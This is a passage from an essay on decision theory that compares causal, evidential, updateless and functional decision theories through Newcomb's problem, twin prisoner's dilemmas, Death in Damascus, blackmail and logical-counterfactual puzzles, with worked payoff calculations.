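| Innards | 5r | 5r + 1 | −1 |
| Algorithm output | 5s + 5r(1 − s) | s + (5r + 1)(1 − s) | 5s − 1 |

The terms in r cancel in the last row:

[5s + 5r(1 − s)] − [s + (5r + 1)(1 − s)] = 4s − (1 − s) = 5s − 1.

So an agent that sets its output cooperates if s is above 1/5. At s = 0.5, it expects to gain 1.5 by cooperating, however likely a different sort of Clippy is to cooperate. An agent that sets its innards would cooperate only if having cooperative innards physically caused Clippy to cooperate.

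The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players are psychological twins, and favors setting the action node. Cooperating is a good sign that your twin will cooperate, but it doesn't make them do so, and you are better off defecting whatever they do. Spohn disagrees in *Dependency Equilibria*, where he holds that mutual cooperation can be fully rational even when the game is played once. But he also wants a causal basis for this, and it is hard to see what that could be when nothing physical links the decisions.

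It is unclear how often s exceeds 1/5. Clippy wants paperclips and the agent doesn't, so "the same algorithm" must mean a shared way of choosing that works for different goals. One commenter who favoured setting the output said they might still defect against another human. Most people who study the game at college learn to defect, and people who cooperate by instinct run a different algorithm, "that of being honorable".

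### What would a designer build?

Salamon's outline also suggested judging the options by asking what kind of agent a designer would build if they wanted it to earn as much as possible. Her missing sequel was to look at when each kind of agent is useful, and in what sense.

The outline assumes for simplicity that the results depend only on the agent's policy, which is what it does or would do for each input it might receive, and that the wiring that produces the policy has no other effects. Newcomb's problem fits this assumption if Omega cares only about which boxes the agent will take.

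If a causal decision theorist builds an agent before Omega makes its prediction, the designer's action is building the agent, and this affects both the prediction and the agent's later choice. Building a one-boxer is worth $990,000 and building a two-boxer $11,000, so a designer who would take both boxes in person builds an agent that takes one. Since the agent's wiring makes no difference, the designer can put the whole calculation inside the agent, which then works out what policy its designer would have thought best. Salamon identifies this with UDT. Inside such an agent, "if I one-box" has a definite meaning, which is "if my designer had built a one-boxer".

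Yudkowsky reaches a similar result with a causal agent that can rewrite itself. If it does so at 7 a.m., it will adopt his theory for cases in which its code has physical effects after that time. But if Omega scanned it at 6:59, the rewritten agent still takes both boxes, because no change made at 7 can affect the scan.

The test's result also depends on who the designer is. Against a Clippy that can't examine anything, a causal designer builds a defector, because building a cooperator wouldn't change what Clippy does. A designer who sets algorithm outputs might see the choice as setting what both players send into the game, and so build a cooperator. Salamon saw this regress but thought it harmless, because we learn something by working out which agents build which others. We do learn something, but not which node the first designer should set.

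Designers don't always build agents like themselves, either. A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* imagined submitting a program to a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Clippy's. The other players are TDT agents that have read its code but can't tell whether they are facing it or each other. If you submit a causal agent, each of them expects 2.5 from cooperating (the average of 5 and 0) and 1 from defecting, so they cooperate, while your agent defects and gets 6. A TDT agent would get 5. The commenter concluded that even a TDT designer should submit the causal agent. Yudkowsky replied that he meant his theory for problems in which others respond directly to your decision, and that here they respond to how your decision depends on theirs.

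Policies are hard to list when each player can read the other's. If I have n possible policies, and you can respond to each with "cooperate" or "defect", you have 2ⁿ possible policies. But I can respond to each of yours in the same way, so I must have more than you do. Salamon avoids this in her outline by assuming a finite list of inputs and outputs, and says that such games need some other formalism.

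Her assumption about wiring can also be false. Computation gives off heat, and if that heat affects the world as much as the agent's actions do, the designer has to consider it when choosing the wiring. The best design might then not be an agent that weighs options. Salamon thought this could matter in a distant future where matter computes close to its physical limits.

Limited computing power is a more immediate problem for the assumption that only an agent's policy matters. It is the reason to build an agent that deliberates instead of a lookup table. But as a commenter on the outline pointed out, the agent also has to decide quickly enough to act, so the choice of algorithm affects the results through its running time.

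## Where each choice of node goes wrong, and the repairs tried since

### A predictor that fails just this once

An agent that sets its action node can forecast its own earnings correctly and still make odd claims about the option it turned down. This is clearest when the predictor never errs, as in an example from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). A causal decision theorist who takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000 will say that taking one box would have brought nothing, which implies that an infallible predictor would have made a mistake.

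*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an experiment whose results would match the causal theorist's forecast for one-boxing. An experimenter finds people much like the decision-maker, randomly tells each of them to take one box or two, and records what they get. The experimenter must be an outsider whose assignments Omega can't foresee, so people assigned one box would find the million no more often than anyone else. The forecast is therefore right for people whose choice somebody has overridden. The dispute is over whether it is also right for people who choose for themselves.

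Yudkowsky and Soares think the forecast does real damage in a problem called Death in Damascus. Death, who predicts perfectly, will come for you tomorrow wherever you are. You can stay in Damascus or pay $1,000 to flee to Aleppo, and you value survival at $1,000,000. If q is the chance that Death will be in Damascus, an agent that sets its action calculates

EU(stay) = 1,000,000(1 − q)
EU(flee) = 1,000,000q − 1,000.

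An agent that expects to stay also expects Death in Damascus, so fleeing looks better, but once it expects to flee, staying looks better. In Joyce's repair, the agent keeps revising its expectation until neither option looks better, which happens at q = 0.5005, where both are worth $499,500. But Death will be wherever the agent is, so the agent dies anyway, and about half the time it also pays for the journey.

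Suppose this agent can pay $1 for a truly random coin that even Death can't predict, which would give it an even chance of living. It declines, because it already values its options as though it had that chance. Schwarz replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that most causal theorists don't think their theory gets such cases wrong. But this case is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem, because nobody can complain that Death rewards irrationality. The agent knows that it can't escape Death without the coin and still won't pay a dollar for it. Setting the agent's innards or its algorithm's output solves this, because Death's prediction then changes along with the choice.

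### When would the innards have been different?

A numerical example best shows how much the date of the imagined change matters to an innards agent. In this example, Omega only looks at the dot on your forehead, as in the comments on *Decision theory*, and your dot is blue, so the box is empty.

If you imagine your innards changing this morning, one-boxing gets you nothing and two-boxing gets you $1,000. Now suppose you imagine them changing before Omega made its rule, and let c be the chance that Omega would then have filled the box for blue dots. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × c and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so you one-box if c is above 1 in 1,000.

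One commenter in the thread suggested that such agents might go back to a particular moment, or to their creator's beliefs. Either makes the answer definite, but somebody still has to justify the choice. The commenter also pointed out that setting the algorithm's output leaves a similar gap, because you have to know how Omega arrived at its rule to tell whether the rule would have been different if things like you one-boxed.

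MacDermott and colleagues replace the circuitry with a decision rule, which specifies an action for each possible observation. The rule has its own node above the decision, and Omega's way of predicting has one too. These nodes have no dates, but you still have to decide whether to draw an arrow from your rule to Omega's. Timing also matters again if you try to measure the effect by randomly assigning rules to people, because you can assign them before or after Omega studies the dots.

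### Should the agent use what it sees?

Salamon's post doesn't settle whether an agent should update on its observations before it sets its node. In one comment, she has her agents update first. But an innards agent that goes back to its creator's beliefs ignores everything it has observed.

The difference matters when both boxes are transparent. In this version of Newcomb's problem, Omega has put in the million only if it predicted that you would one-box *on seeing the million there*. You look, and there it is. If you update on this, two-boxing gets you $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000, whichever node you set. If you instead compare policies as they looked before you saw the boxes, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time and an agent that takes both boxes whenever the million is missing, you get

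one-box on seeing the million: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010
two-box on seeing the million: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

The words in italics keep the problem consistent. If Omega simply predicted whether you would one-box, you could decide to one-box only when the million was missing, and any prediction it made would be false. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making predictions depend on the agent's decision rule instead of its decision.

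They also separate three questions that Salamon's choice of node combines: whether the agent sets its decision or its rule, whether it updates, and whether the arrows in its graph represent physical or logical dependence. They test the last with a prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code. A physical change to the result of compiling your code changes only you, while a logical change to how that code compiles also changes your twin.

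In the formulas below, D is the decision, R the decision rule, O what the agent has observed, and U its payoff. In Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), the agent sets the output of its decision function, the fixed procedure that turns its beliefs and goals into an action.

| Theory | Maximizes | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | E(U ∣ D, O) | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
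| Causal | E(U ∣ do(D), O), physical arrows | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updating FDT | E(U ∣ do(D), O), logical arrows | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | E(U ∣ R) | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
| Updateless causal | E(U ∣ do(R)), physical arrows | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | E(U ∣ do(R)), logical arrows | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Logical arrows make a causal theory cooperate with the twin, but they don't explain why FDT leaves the $1,000 in a transparent box, because updateless causal decision theory leaves it there too, using only physical arrows. To leave the money, the agent has to evaluate whole rules and also stop updating, since an agent that chose a rule after updating on the full box would still take both boxes.

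MacDermott and colleagues don't discuss Salamon's options, but her innards agent is much like the updateless causal agent, which cooperates only with players it can physically affect, and her algorithm-output agent is much like FDT. The match is inexact because she didn't specify whether her agents update.

### Refusing to pay the blackmailer

Schwarz thinks it is insane to follow FDT in such cases. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can pay a blackmailer $1 to keep quiet permanently. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer choose not to be.

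FDT's advice depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts people. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, paying costs $1,000 and exposure costs $1,000,000. An agent that would pay always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. If the blackmailer mistakenly targets a refuser with probability e, a refuser loses $1,000,000e on average, so an FDT agent refuses only if e is below 1 in 1,000. At Schwarz's price of $1, with ruin still counted as a $1,000,000 loss, it refuses only if e is below 1 in 1,000,000. This makes the case much rarer than it sounds, but Schwarz does stipulate an extremely reliable blackmailer. If that blackmailer makes a mistake and targets an FDT agent, the agent refuses to pay $1 and is ruined.

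Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the conclusion is odd, but reply that a causal agent would gladly bind itself in advance to refuse, and that if binding yourself is rational, so is predictably acting as if you had. They also compare the transparent boxes with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in the desert, and a driver who is very good at detecting lies will rescue you only if you will pay her $1,000 in town. Once there, you gain nothing by paying, just as you gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 in the box. Yet many people who would take both boxes think you should pay the driver. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust, though that also weakens any support FDT gets from the desert case.

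Each side can also show that its agents do better. Schwarz compares agents already in the same situation, where the causal agent pays $1 and keeps its reputation. Yudkowsky and Soares average over the situations that each kind of agent tends to end up in. They limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand, but admit they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz argues that their interpretation of fairness is tailored to FDT.

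His best counterexample, Procreation, is aimed at the logical arrows. You know that having children would make you miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children. An agent that set only its own rule, with physical arrows, would not have children, since its rule has no effect on its father. But the kind of arrow that leads to misery here also gets an FDT agent to cooperate with its twin, and it isn't obvious how to keep the cooperation while avoiding the misery.

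Schwarz prefers to keep causal decision theory and change what the agent wants. Someone proud enough to prefer mutual ruin won't pay a blackmailer, and someone who cares as much about their twin's prison sentence as their own won't defect. An agent like this still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise. This may well work as a way to design agents, but an agent with purely selfish goals can't use it to work out what "would" happen.

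### Which algorithm are you running?

An agent that sets its algorithm's output needs to know which algorithm it runs. One commenter on Salamon's post worried about hardware errors, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit and makes the agent output something its algorithm would not. Another answered that Pearl's graphs already give every node its own unknown outside influence, so a rare error makes Omega slightly less accurate.

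For Newcomb's problem, this is a good answer. Let f be the chance that you are running the algorithm Omega modelled, and suppose that otherwise its prediction has nothing to do with your choice. If Omega predicts that algorithm perfectly, one-boxing is ahead by

1,000,000f − 1,000,

so f only has to exceed 1 in 1,000.

The first commenter wanted the theory to represent the possibility of error anyway, since people can at least consider that they might have brain damage. They proposed a "selector" node that determines which algorithm runs. The other commenter objected that setting this node would cut its link with Omega's prediction, and that link was the reason for having an algorithm node. They ended up proposing surgery on each candidate node in turn, with the results weighted by the chance that the node is the right one. This is reasonable, but it requires the agent to have a list of candidates.

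In the thread about "Platonic" computation, the commenter who wanted to compare thinking processes directly did so because, in practice, you may never know whether two programs give the same results for the same inputs. No general method can decide this for every pair of programs. Someone replied that "Platonic computation" only meant describing a mind as an abstract neural network instead of as particles. This makes the phrase less mysterious, but we still have to choose how to describe the mind.

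In October 2009, the economist Robin Hanson argued in *What Program Are You?* that no unique program corresponds to a physical object, because you can divide the object into program and data in a huge number of ways. If you treat the laws of physics as your program and the arrangement of your particles as its data, you run the same program as everything else and should choose as if you controlled it all. If you count every distinct physical state as a different program, you control only yourself. Yudkowsky's theory would then give different advice for different divisions.

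Yudkowsky replied that the node stands for a specific mathematical fact, the result of the calculation that picks the best action, not for the agent's whole brain. The agent supposes a result and works out what else follows. If a calculator shows 6 after you type 3 + 3, you can treat this as a fact about addition, even numbers or a particular arrangement of transistors. Sound reasoning from any of these should give compatible conclusions about other calculators. He left open what to do if the agent can only approximate the calculation.

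Another commenter suggested giving the agent its division into program and data, much as Bayesians start from a given prior. They said causal decision theory needs something similar, because nothing in it stops you from identifying with both players in a prisoner's dilemma. This is fair, but in practice everyone agrees where one player's body ends, and there is no such agreement about algorithms. Yudkowsky's reply avoids choosing a division only if the agent can work out what follows from a supposed output. He called the part that would do this a "magic module", to remind himself that he didn't understand it.

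### Arrows from mathematical facts

In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Gary Drescher showed how the module could go wrong. Yudkowsky had told him that another computation depends on yours if supposing an output for yours lets you infer an output for the other. Drescher returned to the transparent boxes and added a distant digit of pi, which you can't compute and which, as far as you know, has a 10% chance of being zero. Omega fills the box if either you would one-box on seeing the million or the digit is zero, but not both.

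You see the million. If you one-box, you can infer that the digit isn't zero, and if you two-box, you can infer that it is. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit depends on your choice. An agent that badly wanted the digit to be zero would therefore two-box, even though doing so can't change pi.

Yudkowsky suggested two repairs. One was to draw a graph of which mathematical facts make others true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat what you learn by observation differently from what you learn by mathematical reasoning. The box's contents would be a physical effect of both your choice and the digit, so surgery on your choice would change the contents and leave the digit alone. He conceded that this looked a bit ad hoc. Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold, because when you learn from a theorem-proving program that a conjecture is true, it is unclear whether you learned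 it by reasoning or by observation.

Evaluating policies without updating on the full box also avoids the mistake. Leaving aside the value of the digit, the sums are

one-box on seeing the million: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 900,100
two-box on seeing the million: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

If a zero is worth $1 billion to you, it adds $100 million to both lines, so you one-box. But this calculation assumes that Omega's prediction changes with your policy and the digit doesn't. We find that obvious, but an agent needs a rule for working out which of the two changes.

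FDT doesn't provide one. Yudkowsky and Soares first write the theory with an operator called "true", which would change the agent's beliefs to what they would be if some mathematical statement held. They say it isn't clear how to define this operator, so they assume that the agent already has a graph of the logical dependencies and do ordinary surgery on it. They say that finding the graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

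Schwarz doubts that the supposition makes sense. If FDT in fact one-boxes, then "FDT two-boxes" is a mathematical falsehood and anything follows from it, including that the box contains a round square. He also asks whether supposing that FDT gives a different answer to one problem leaves its answers to other problems unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about statements that may turn out to be contradictory. Their point helps an agent that is still deliberating, because the agent doesn't yet know which supposition is false, but it doesn't determine which other facts the agent should change.

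In 2010, Vladimir Nesov and other LessWrong contributors tried to design an agent that needs no causal graph. The agent knows its own program, A, and a program, W, that computes its payoff. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs *a*, then W outputs *w*", and takes the action with the best proven payoff. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, W runs A once to determine what goes in the box and again to make the choice, so the agent can prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000.

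The known difficulty is the one in Goodman's butter example. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it can prove any payoff for that action. Suppose it can take $5 or $10, and the first proof it finds is that taking the $10 yields nothing. It then takes the $5, which makes "if A takes the $10, W outputs 0" true, because A doesn't take the $10. Such self-supporting proofs can exist even in a sound system. One repair is to have the agent immediately take any action it proves it won't take. If the system is sound, the agent then can't find such a proof. But it still needs exact proofs about the world, which real agents seldom have.

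In 2023, MacDermott and colleagues still considered this an unsolved problem for FDT, because nobody could say even in principle how an agent would learn the effects of a logical intervention. They suggested that updateless evidential decision theory is probably an adequate substitute. It requires only the correlations between decision rules and payoffs, and it gives the same answers as FDT in all three of their test problems.

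An updateless evidential agent also seems to avoid a trap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe for ordinary evidential agents. An honest predictor sends you a letter only if either your house has no termites and you will pay $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and you won't pay. Termites would cost you $1,000,000. Once you have the letter, paying is strong evidence that your house has no termites, so an ordinary evidential agent pays. But if t is the chance of termites, a policy of paying costs 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) on average and a policy of refusing costs 1,000,000t, so an updateless evidential agent refuses. According to MacDermott and colleagues, such an agent seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as a close relative of the chewing-gum case. It works out its "woulds" by conditioning on its own decision rule, without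 surgery on any node.
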